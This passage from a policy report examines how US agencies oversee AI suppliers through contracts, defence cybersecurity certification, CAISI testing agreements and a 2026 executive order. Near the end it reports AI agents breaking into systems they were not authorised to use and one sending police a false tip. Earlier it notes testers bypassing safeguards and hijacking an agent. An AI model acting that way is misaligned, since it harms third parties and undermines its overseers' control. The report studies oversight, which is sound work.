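The documents are least useful for establishing intent. A model card may report good scores on a bias test but will not usually explain why the developer chose that test or whether it discarded others. The executive order's neutrality principle forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements, but the department could hardly prove intent from a model card. The Energy Department's clause partly avoids this difficulty because it also covers a model's default behaviour, whatever the cause.

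Even a statistically clear tilt may not be a fault. If the evidence is worse for one side's policies in the test, a truthful model should treat those policies more harshly. The two principles then seem to conflict, and someone in the department has to decide which policies deserved the harsher answers. A disputed number in an engineering report is much easier to settle, because the department can look it up.

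The reseller could also address the bias simply by instructing the chatbot to mention both sides of any question about carbon taxes. That would improve the next answer the analyst gets but might leave the model just as biased on nuclear power. The department should therefore keep some of its questions secret for the second test. If the bias comes from the training, the reseller will need the developer's help, which the department may have no contractual right to demand.

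### Does a $1 price weaken the buyer?

Withholding payment gives an agency little leverage over a developer when the product is almost free. Under OneGov, GSA's programme for negotiating prices across the government, several developers offered agencies access to their models for $1.

A low price could also affect GSA's other penalties. Both of its drafts make a contractor liable for the reasonable costs of shutting down a system if the government terminates the contract over a violation of the neutrality principles. The June draft caps this liability at a percentage of the contract's value, and the contracting officer sets the percentage at award. On a $1 contract, even a 100% cap would limit the liability to $1. GSA could fix this by setting a minimum sum or basing the cap on the normal commercial price.

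Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* argues that $1 offers entrench the companies that make them and shut out smaller competitors that cannot match the price. The group adds that proprietary features make it harder to switch suppliers later.

But cheap trials can help a careful buyer, because an agency that has spent almost nothing can try several models and drop any that fail its tests. GSA's USAi platform makes comparison easier by letting federal employees experiment with models from several developers. The developers presumably offered such low prices in the hope of larger sales later, which gives an agency leverage as long as it is willing to buy from someone else.

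Anthropic changed its pricing shortly before its $1 offer was due to expire on 31 October 2026. A deal with GSA announced on 27 October gives government bodies 40% off usage-based prices with no minimum spend (Business Today, 2026). The company estimates that the deal could save the government $1 billion. If the discount accounts for the whole saving, the government would pay $1.5 billion for usage that would cost $2.5 billion at full price.

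An agency that pays by usage has a meaningful sum to withhold, and without a minimum commitment it can also use the model less. That sum grows as staff use the model more, but so does their dependence on it. Anthropic reports that weekly users of its government product have increased about eightfold since February.

Near-free supply therefore improves an agency's bargaining position mainly at the start, if the agency uses the trial to compare suppliers and keeps a second one ready. It weakens that position when staff build their work around one model before the agency has settled its terms. GSA's draft clause would reduce this risk by requiring vendors to let agencies export their data in open formats, although staff would still have to learn a new system if the agency switched.

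GSA may have more leverage than any single agency because it negotiates for many of them. Anthropic's discount extends to Congress, the courts, and state, local and tribal governments, which M-26-04 does not cover. GSA could negotiate a safety test as part of the discount so that all these buyers benefit from it.

### Arguments over using purchases to shape models

Supporters say that the government, as a customer, is using these clauses to specify what it wants to buy. An official who uses a chatbot to summarise research needs accurate answers, and citizens of every party pay for the service. M-26-04 covers what agencies buy and does not restrict what developers sell to anyone else. The Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a comment on the March draft, supports GSA's aim of secure procurement.

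This argument is strong for accuracy and security, which any buyer would want. It is weaker for neutrality, because the government has a political interest in how a model describes its policies. An official could use a notice of bias to press a vendor to soften accurate criticism. GSA's revised draft provides some protection by requiring the government to explain the basis for a termination, but a vendor that depends on federal sales may change its model before any termination.

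Critics also doubt that anyone can measure objectivity well enough to enforce it. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy made "model objectivity" a buying criterion. In R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Mark Dalton, the free-market think tank's technology policy director, agreed that military AI must be factually accurate but asked what "objectivity" means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions. An agency could test a model on past cases with known outcomes, but it would have no known answer to compare against when the question is what an adversary plans to do next.

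Purchase terms could also affect people who never use a government system, because a developer may find it cheaper to change its main model than to maintain a separate version for federal customers. Everyone benefits if the change makes the model more truthful, but if it makes the model avoid political subjects, the public gets a less useful product because of a contract it had no say in. Agencies can limit this effect by asking for changes only to the instructions given to their own version, but a fault that comes from training would have to be fixed in the model itself.

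## Security rules for defence suppliers, from self-assessment to outside assessment

The Defense Department has required its suppliers to protect certain unclassified information since 2016, and for most of that time suppliers have assessed their own compliance. Auditors and whistleblowers have found that some of those assessments were inaccurate. Cybersecurity is therefore a well-documented case of a funder relying on its suppliers' word, and it suggests what might happen if agencies let AI developers assess their own safety work.

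### The duties and the score

The strictest of these rules protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), which agencies must handle carefully under a law, regulation or government-wide policy even though it is not secret. Engineering drawings for a missile part could be CUI. Contracts with suppliers that keep CUI on their own computers normally include a clause from DFARS, the department's supplement to the FAR.

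That clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), requires "adequate security", meaning protection "commensurate with the consequences and probability of loss, misuse, or unauthorized access". A supplier and an agency could disagree about what that definition requires, but suppliers must also implement NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, such as limiting who can log in and monitoring the network for attacks. They had until the end of 2017 to do so, according to Baker Tilly's *FAQ Cyber DFARS and government contracting*.

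Suppliers must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it if it affects the protected information or the systems that hold it. They have to preserve images of those systems and give the department access to equipment if it asks. Since the 72 hours start at discovery, a supplier that monitors its network badly may miss incidents and never report them.

Since late 2020, suppliers have also had to score themselves and post the result in a department database. A supplier starts with 110 points and subtracts five, three or one for each missing control, depending on how much the control matters. The larger deductions can bring a very insecure supplier's score as low as −203.

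### How accurate the suppliers' claims were

GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) traces the department's change of approach to a 2019 audit in which its Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently implement the required controls. Some lacked basics such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication, which requires users to provide a second proof of identity. The department's contracting offices had no process for checking whether contractors had implemented the controls. The auditors examined only about ten contractors and did not choose them to be representative, so the audit is good evidence that serious failures existed but weak evidence of how common they were.

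The clearest comparison between a supplier's claim and an outsider's finding is from MORSECORP, a contractor for the Army and Air Force. In January 2021 the company posted a score of 104 for one of its systems. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the score at −142. MORSECORP did not correct the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

The two scores are 246 points apart on a 313-point scale. The system could have deteriorated in the eighteen months between them, but hardly by that much. In Defense and Munitions, the contracts lawyer Jack Walbran notes that the company admitted to scoring itself inaccurately and not correcting the score. The case does not show how far a typical supplier exaggerates, because prosecutors are more likely to pursue large discrepancies.

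The government brought its claims under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. MORSECORP settled for $4.6 million in March 2025. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes this as the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

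The Act also lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. The person who sued MORSECORP was its head of security, according to Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. The Department of Justice put his share at $851,000. A reward of that size can help the funder learn about false scores at little cost, since the people most likely to know about them work for the supplier.

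In November 2026, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to a larger settlement of $13 million. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) explains that the government accused them of lacking required controls and security plans, using a cloud provider without ensuring that it met the rules, and submitting inaccurate assessments. The government did not allege that anyone had stolen data, so prosecutors could act on the false assurance without waiting for a theft.

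These penalties are large enough to deter a small company, but only if it thinks it is likely enough to be caught. If meeting the rules would cost it $600,000, roughly the highest figure officials cite for a small business, and a false score would cost it $4.6 million, it would need to expect at least a 13% chance of being caught. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025), MORSECORP's was only the ninth settlement under an enforcement initiative that began in 2021. If even 10,000 suppliers had overstated their scores, nine settlements would be fewer than one in 1,000. More cases may be under way, since courts keep whistleblower suits sealed at first, but there would have to be far more of them to bring the chance to 13%.

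Broader data on compliance are weak. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on two surveys of defence contractors, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell products or services that help contractors comply, so they benefit when contractors feel unprepared. Still, we would expect a gap between contractors' confidence and their ability to prove compliance if they seldom have to show anyone their evidence.

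### What the certification programme was meant to change

In its defence act for 2020, Congress told the department to develop a consistent framework for suppliers' cybersecurity. In response, the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, then simplified it after complaints about its complexity and cost. CMMC mostly checks controls that suppliers already had to have. The main planned change was to move from self-assessment to outside assessment.

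| Level | Information the supplier handles | Controls | Who was to assess it | During the 2026 suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract information | 15 | The supplier, every year | No change |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The supplier, or an accredited outside organisation if the CUI is defence-related, every three years | The supplier only |
| 3 | CUI that needs the most protection | 134 | The department's own assessors, every three years | Agencies may not require it |

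A company must reach the required level before it can win a contract, while the department has the most leverage. Suppliers at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. A false affirmation can make a supplier liable under the False Claims Act.

Outside assessment has its own conflict of interest. The supplier chooses and pays the assessor, who may hope to be hired again in three years. The department tried to limit the conflict through an accreditation body, the Cyber AB, which authorises the assessors and hears appeals. The department also inspected the assessors' own networks.

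### Conditional status as a form of deferral

CMMC lets a supplier win a contract before it has every control in place. A supplier at Level 2 can get "conditional" status if it scores at least 88 out of 110 and has a plan of action for the remaining controls. It then has 180 days to complete the plan. The supplier cannot postpone the most important controls, however high its score.

Suppose a small company that makes drone parts lacks 12 one-point controls. It also loses three points because it encrypts its CUI with software that has not passed the required federal validation. Its score is 110 − 12 − 3 = 95. It can get conditional status because the rules allow suppliers to meet most one-point controls later and make an exception for this encryption problem.

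If the company had validated encryption but no multifactor authentication, which is worth five points, it would score 93 and get no status. It would also fail if it lacked 23 one-point controls, since its score of 87 would be below the threshold of 88. MORSECORP scored −142 in an outside assessment, 230 points below the threshold.

With its score of 95, the company can win a contract and start receiving drawings at once. If any control is still missing after 180 days, its conditional status expires. The department can then use its ordinary contract remedies, and the company cannot win further work at that level with that system until it gets a new status. If the company finishes in time, its final status lasts three years from the date of the conditional one, so finishing later does not extend it.

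This deferral is much safer than agreeing to settle an AI system's safety tests later. When the department makes the award, it knows which controls the supplier lacks, and both sides know the deadline and the consequence of missing it. The drawings are still less secure for up to six months, but that risk is limited and the department knowingly accepted it.

According to the website of the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, a supplier that assessed itself also assesses whether it has completed its plan. This final check is the weak point, because a supplier that exaggerated its first score could exaggerate again 180 days later.

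### Why the department stopped the rollout

The department planned to introduce CMMC over three years. Phase 1, which relied mainly on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. Phase 2, due a year later, was to require outside assessments much more often, but the department suspended it on 13 July 2026. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* quotes a memorandum in which the chief information officer described the programme's burdens as "significant and often prohibitive", especially for small businesses and companies new to defence work.

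The Small Business Administration estimates that the costs affect more than 100,000 small businesses and approach $600,000 for some of them. The department's earlier estimates were much lower, from $4,042 to $117,768 depending on the type of assessment. The figures probably measure different things, since the department was estimating the cost of the assessment and a company's full bill also includes the controls. Defenders of CMMC can fairly reply that suppliers with CUI should have paid for most of those controls by 2017. A supplier that had honestly reported a score of 110 would have few controls left to pay for.

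But even the assessment and preparation can be expensive for a very small company. Lyndon Lattie, of the five-person company SmartCert, told a House subcommittee on 18 November that he had been quoted just under $200,000, including any repairs needed to pass. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that he still opposed lowering the standard. He wanted the department to mark CUI more precisely, so that fewer companies would need the assessment. Another witness, Allison Giddens of the manufacturer Win-Tech, warned that companies could lose specialist subcontractors, such as those that heat-treat metal, if the subcontractors could not meet the rules.

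There were also few assessors. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment organisations and 290 certified lead assessors in December 2025. If 50,000 suppliers (an invented figure) needed an assessment every three years, each lead assessor would have to complete more than one a week. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell commercial products and services to the government, supported the suspension because the shortage was driving up prices. A slower rollout would also have addressed the shortage, but it would have left more suppliers unchecked in the meantime.

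The department had done little to prepare for the shortage. Officials told GAO that they had not documented outside factors such as the number of assessors because these were beyond their control, and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme. By September 2025, only 267 of the department's own staff had completed the introductory CMMC course. Officials hoped to train about 113,000 within a year of the programme's start.

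Critics also worry about paper compliance, where a supplier assembles documents for an assessor and then neglects security once the assessor has left. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wants the programme to rely less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The yearly affirmation only partly addresses the problem, because suppliers make it themselves. More frequent automated checks might help more, but they could not show whether staff follow the written procedures.

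The Cyber AB, which depends on the programme, supports cutting duplicate paperwork but rejects the charge of bureaucracy because private firms do the assessing. Some suppliers also seem to value an independent check. In a survey by Redspin, which sells outside assessments, 78.2% of respondents either had an outside certificate or were still working towards certification, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Only 23.3% of the prime contractors surveyed, which hold contracts directly with the department, were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors. This result is more telling because prime contractors bear the consequences of a subcontractor's mistakes and so have their own reason to want proof.

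The audit and the settlements establish that some suppliers lacked controls they had promised. That is a good reason to check, but it does not show that a full outside assessment every three years is the best way to do so. None of this evidence shows whether certified suppliers lose less data.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Suppliers still have to implement the 110 controls, report incidents and assess themselves. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains that officials may not require outside assessments during the suspension and must remove the requirement from current solicitations and existing contracts. The department says it will also carry out "select government-led assessments". Even if these are rare, they could deter false scores if the penalties are high, as with other random inspections.

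A reform task force received more than 1,100 responses from industry, and SC Media reports that over half supported the suspension. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October. Lattie testified that the task force had also concluded clearer marking of CUI would do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. Phase 2 was still suspended when he testified, eight days after its scheduled start.

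For now, the department is again relying mainly on self-assessment, the method the 2019 audit discredited. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, a paper for military suppliers in North Carolina, argues that enforcement now depends more on whether those self-assessments are accurate.

### What Congress ordered for AI suppliers

Existing security rules protect the government's information more than they protect an AI model. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) does not include information that a company keeps in its own systems and that did not come from an agency or from work for one. A developer's model weights would therefore usually not count as CUI, however damaging their theft would be, though weights fine-tuned on the department's data might.

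Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, is meant to close this gap. It requires the Defense Department to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires, covering dangers such as theft, tampering and corrupted training data. The department must weigh the requirements' costs against their benefits and work with industry and universities, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), it must then add the framework to DFARS and CMMC, so that it binds contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department.

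The neighbouring section 1512 applies to the department itself. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* reports that section 1512 gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt an AI security policy covering a system's whole life and threats specific to AI. The department does not appear to have published the section 1513 framework, or proposed contract clauses based on it, by late November. If the department used CMMC as it stands, AI developers would assess themselves.

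The framework will not automatically apply to developers under OTs, which are exempt from DFARS. An agreements officer can write the same duties into an OT, and the department seems to have expected some to do so. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports that, under the July 2026 instructions, agreements officers as well as contracting officers had to remove outside assessments. Among ordinary purchases, contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products are also exempt from the security clause, according to ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*.

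The 72-hour reporting duty leaves a similar gap. If a developer's AI agent broke into another company's network during a test, as happened in 2026, the developer might not have to report it to the department under this clause unless the incident affected protected information or systems. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* proposes an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme for the department.

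### Why AI safety is harder to score

MORSECORP's consultant could show that the company's score was wrong because both had used the same list of 110 controls. An assessor can check, for example, whether a system requires a second proof of identity. Much AI safety work has no agreed list of this kind, so two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a developer had searched hard enough for dangerous behaviour without either necessarily being wrong.

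An agency could write its own list, but developers might then neglect unlisted work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Cybersecurity has this problem too, since attackers look for what the list omits. The problem is probably worse for AI because researchers are still discovering what can go wrong.

A list would also go out of date quickly. NIST revised its security controls in May 2024, and CMMC was still using the previous revision more than two years later. The Cyber AB and its training arm told GAO that updating courses and exams could take up to a year after the government settled new rules. An assessment valid for three years would also outlast many AI models.

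Outside assessment should carry over fairly well to the security part of AI safety. An assessor can check whether a developer encrypts its model weights, limits who can copy them and records who does. An assessor can also check some promises about testing, such as giving an outside evaluator access before release or retesting after a major update.

Agencies could make more use of the False Claims Act if they asked developers for specific facts. A statement that a model has had "adequate safety testing" is almost impossible to prove false. But suppose a developer states that ten people spent 400 hours trying to make the model give weapons advice, and that the developer has disclosed every success. If that were false, one of the ten could reveal it. A true statement of this kind would not establish that the model is safe, but the agency would know what work it had paid for.

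## Testing agreements and incident disclosure

An agency learns from its contracts mainly about the product it is buying. The developer may also have a stronger, unreleased model, or may have had an accident while testing one. The US government relies mostly on voluntary testing agreements with developers, separate from any purchase, to find out about such models and accidents.

### The agreements with the Commerce Department

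In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed the first two testing agreements, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes these memoranda of understanding as a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. A memorandum of understanding normally records what the parties intend to do without legally binding them to do it.

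In 2025 the Trump administration re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic then renegotiated their agreements with it to fit the president's AI Action Plan, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

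According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers under these agreements often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, instead of seeing only the refusals an ordinary customer would see. Testing can also take place in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may participate.

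NIST's announcements do not mention a power to delay a release after a bad result or a duty to report incidents, and they do not give the confidentiality terms. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. Transformer also reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the three new agreements.

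NIST also does not describe how a bad test result would reach a contracting officer. CAISI shares its work with a task force of experts from several agencies, so an expert at the Defense Department might learn that a model had failed a test. But the official buying that model might not, and a confidentiality term could prevent the expert from telling them. An agency could avoid this by requiring the developer, as a condition of the purchase, to let CAISI share its results with the buyer.

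### What the tests have found

The American and British institutes published their first joint evaluation in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers gave the model publicly available hacking challenges, in which it had to break into a simulated computer and find a hidden piece of text. It solved 32.5% of them, while the best comparison model solved 35%. They also asked it to improve other machine learning models, on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the most that humans had achieved. It averaged 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model. They also tried publicly known tricks for getting around its safeguards, and most of them worked.

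That last result was useful but hardly surprising, since similar tricks had worked on other companies' models. CAISI's 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, is a better example of the government finding something a developer had missed. The testers found two new security flaws and, by combining them with a way of hijacking the agent, could take control of the computer session about half the time. OpenAI reported that September that it had fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

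This is good evidence for voluntary testing. OpenAI had strong reasons to look for such flaws itself, and outsiders with early access still found a new one. But the public knows about it because OpenAI and CAISI chose to describe it, and a developer might be less willing to disclose a flaw it could not fix in a day.

In June 2026 officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and another White House official about the reports (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

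The halt may not cover Chinese models. NIST's page for the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the name the administration gave the office in autumn 2026. It lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. If the office can publish assessments of Chinese models but not American ones, readers will learn less about the models that American agencies are most likely to buy.

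Transformer examined two new model cards, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. Both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, because its results could be classified or the developers could have left them out. But CAISI has far less money than the British institute. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and Transformer counts about $5 million more a year from a government technology loan. By comparison, a single developer's prototype agreement with the Pentagon can be worth up to $200 million.

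CAISI has also lost two directors. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports, citing two former officials, that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, but outsiders would have trouble noticing altered or suppressed findings while the centre's reports on American models remain unpublished.

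### What Executive Order 14409 added

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, a few weeks after officials were alarmed by how well Anthropic's Mythos model could find weaknesses in software.

The first is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. After consulting other officials, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers cannot opt out of this benchmarking, and the government will share the results with them only "as appropriate" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA would still need a developer's help to examine a model that nobody outside the company can use.

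The second is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks. The developer and the government choose those partners together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the partners, which could be earlier than public release. Many press accounts instead describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

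The order explicitly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also does not make access a condition of any grant or contract. Its one provision on grant money directs the White House budget office to look for existing funds that could support research on using AI to find software vulnerabilities.

| | 2024 memoranda | 2026 CAISI agreements | Framework under the order |
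|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Any developer of a covered model that volunteers |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Who examines the model | The US institute | CAISI, sometimes with other agencies | Officials from several agencies; the NSA director decides what is covered |
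| Confidentiality | No terms announced | No terms announced | The order requires confidentiality and nondisclosure protections |
| Power to delay release | None announced | None announced | None under the order |

The White House reviewed a draft of the framework with developers on 4 August and has kept it private. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The administration completed the framework that month but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

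According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), people briefed on the draft said it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but defines neither term. One source said the definition amounted to telling companies they would know such a model when they were making one. Axios also reported that it was unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner and whether foreign governments could.

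The framework excludes open models. This makes some sense, because a 30-day review can't keep a model from anyone once its weights are published. But the review would have been most useful before publication, when the developer could still change its mind. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) notes that the exclusion leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Some makers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

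During the review, the framework would keep models in high-security environments, log who uses them and limit employees' access. Fortune's interpretation is that the access limits may apply to the developer's own staff. If so, they would hinder the developer, which might want to keep improving the model, but they would also reduce one of the main risks, since several of the year's incidents happened while developers were testing models themselves.

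The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as assessors, with agencies keeping the final decision. These centres do not depend on developers' money, because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, but they do depend on the Defense Department's and might find it awkward to fail a model the department was in a hurry to use. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. This seems an easy improvement, since the criteria for giving companies early access need not reveal anything about the classified tests.

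### When the government did stop a release

In June 2026 the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market by placing them under export controls. It worked with Anthropic on the models' security before allowing them back. According to Transformer, the government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. OpenAI released that model on 9 July.

CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But Transformer reports that the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, and that the tests had little influence on them. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, technically imposed the controls, but there was little connection between the testing office and the power to block the model.

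After June, a developer might reasonably doubt how voluntary the testing was. A developer can refuse access without breaking any rule, but the government can restrict its model by other means. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that the review windows and trusted partners could become requirements in practice. This gives the government some leverage over developers that hardly need its contracts, but the leverage is unpredictable because neither the developer nor the public knows in advance which test result would lead to a restriction.

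### What the 2026 incidents revealed

In several incidents in 2026, developers' AI agents accessed computer systems they were not supposed to access. Forlini reported that by 4 August OpenAI had confirmed that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic had confirmed three similar intrusions by its models. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth intrusion by 10 September.

The table's dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and those for Anthropic's first three incidents come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Where only a public statement gives a date, the table shows the latest date by which a government could have known.

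| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When governments knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems during tests | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July, when Anthropic made the incidents public |
| OpenAI agent reaches an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Of the attack by 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed it; of OpenAI's part by the end of July |

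The Australian government heard about the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened. OpenAI itself did not know for the first 44 to 74 of those days, depending on when in August it found out. Hugging Face announced the attack against it four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

Judging by these dates, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known what had gone wrong for much of the delay. The usual account of an information gap, in which the developer knows and the government does not, therefore fits only part of it. A duty to report would not have shortened the rest. To shorten it, a government would have to require the developer to monitor its agents well enough to notice when one leaves the system it is supposed to be working in.

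The rest of the delay in the Medicare case is easier to blame on the lack of a deadline. The Australian government learned of the incident at least ten days after OpenAI discovered it, and perhaps as many as 40. Under a deadline like the one for defence suppliers, which is 72 hours from discovery, OpenAI would have had to report by 3 September at the latest, and the government would have known at least a week earlier than it did. OpenAI may have used some of the time to establish what had happened, and an early report can be wrong. But an agency can start checking its own records from a very incomplete report, and the developer can correct the details later.

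No published US funding term appears to have required notice of these incidents. The readable parts of the Pentagon's prototype agreements include no duty to report an accident, and the 72-hour rule for defence suppliers would probably not have applied. A redacted section of one agreement might contain a wider duty, but that would presumably mean notifying the Pentagon, which would then have had to decide whether to tell Australia.

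Axios reported in September that the White House framework has no public standard for reporting incidents. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. A standard would have to define what counts as an incident. A rule that covered only computer break-ins, for example, would not require anyone to report a case described by the Associated Press, in which an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

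Earlier testing might have caught some of this behaviour, but only if it had covered the steps the agents took. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent could pass that test after making a serious mistake along the way, such as entering a system it wasn't authorised to use. To catch such mistakes, testers have to read the full record of what the agent did, which takes far more work and requires the developer to share the record.

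### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord on AI safety with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to set up internal controls and a board committee on the subject, and to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also agreed to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

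The accord addresses the year's incidents more directly than Executive Order 14409 does, and it gives auditors a fairly clear question to answer. The public can also more easily hold companies to a promise they signed in front of the president. But the accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

The administration had not said by early November how it would monitor the companies. The Associated Press notes that developers can also limit what outside evaluators see or stop working with them. A company could choose a lenient auditor unless the accord adds a body like the one that accredits cybersecurity assessors for defence suppliers. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn wonders what role is left for government testing if developers hire their own evaluators. CAISI could, for example, check the auditors'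 work on a few models each year, which would cost much less than auditing every model itself.

### Voluntary access, funding conditions or law

The best argument for voluntary access is that testers get more from a willing developer. A developer would probably hesitate to hand a model without safeguards to an office that could cancel its contracts because of what the model did. Voluntary agreements are also quick to change, and CAISI can use them to examine models that no agency is buying. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while in court with the Pentagon, although Claims Journal noted that the dispute might complicate any such arrangement.

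The weakness of these agreements is that a developer can decline testing when it matters most. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* says it is easy to imagine a company rushing a model to market instead of waiting for the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the review could also miss dangerous models if the government defines "covered" too narrowly or if 30 days is too short. Secrecy makes these failures hard to notice. According to the Service, the 2024 agreements provided no public transparency about testing, and a critic in Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that a decision made entirely inside an intelligence agency is hard to contest.

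If funding depended on access for testing, any company that wanted to sell to the government would have to provide access that is now voluntary. An agency could require a CAISI test before award and again after each major change to the model. Developers might cooperate less candidly, since any fault the testers found could lose them a sale. The requirement would also end with the contract and would not apply to developers that do not sell to the government.

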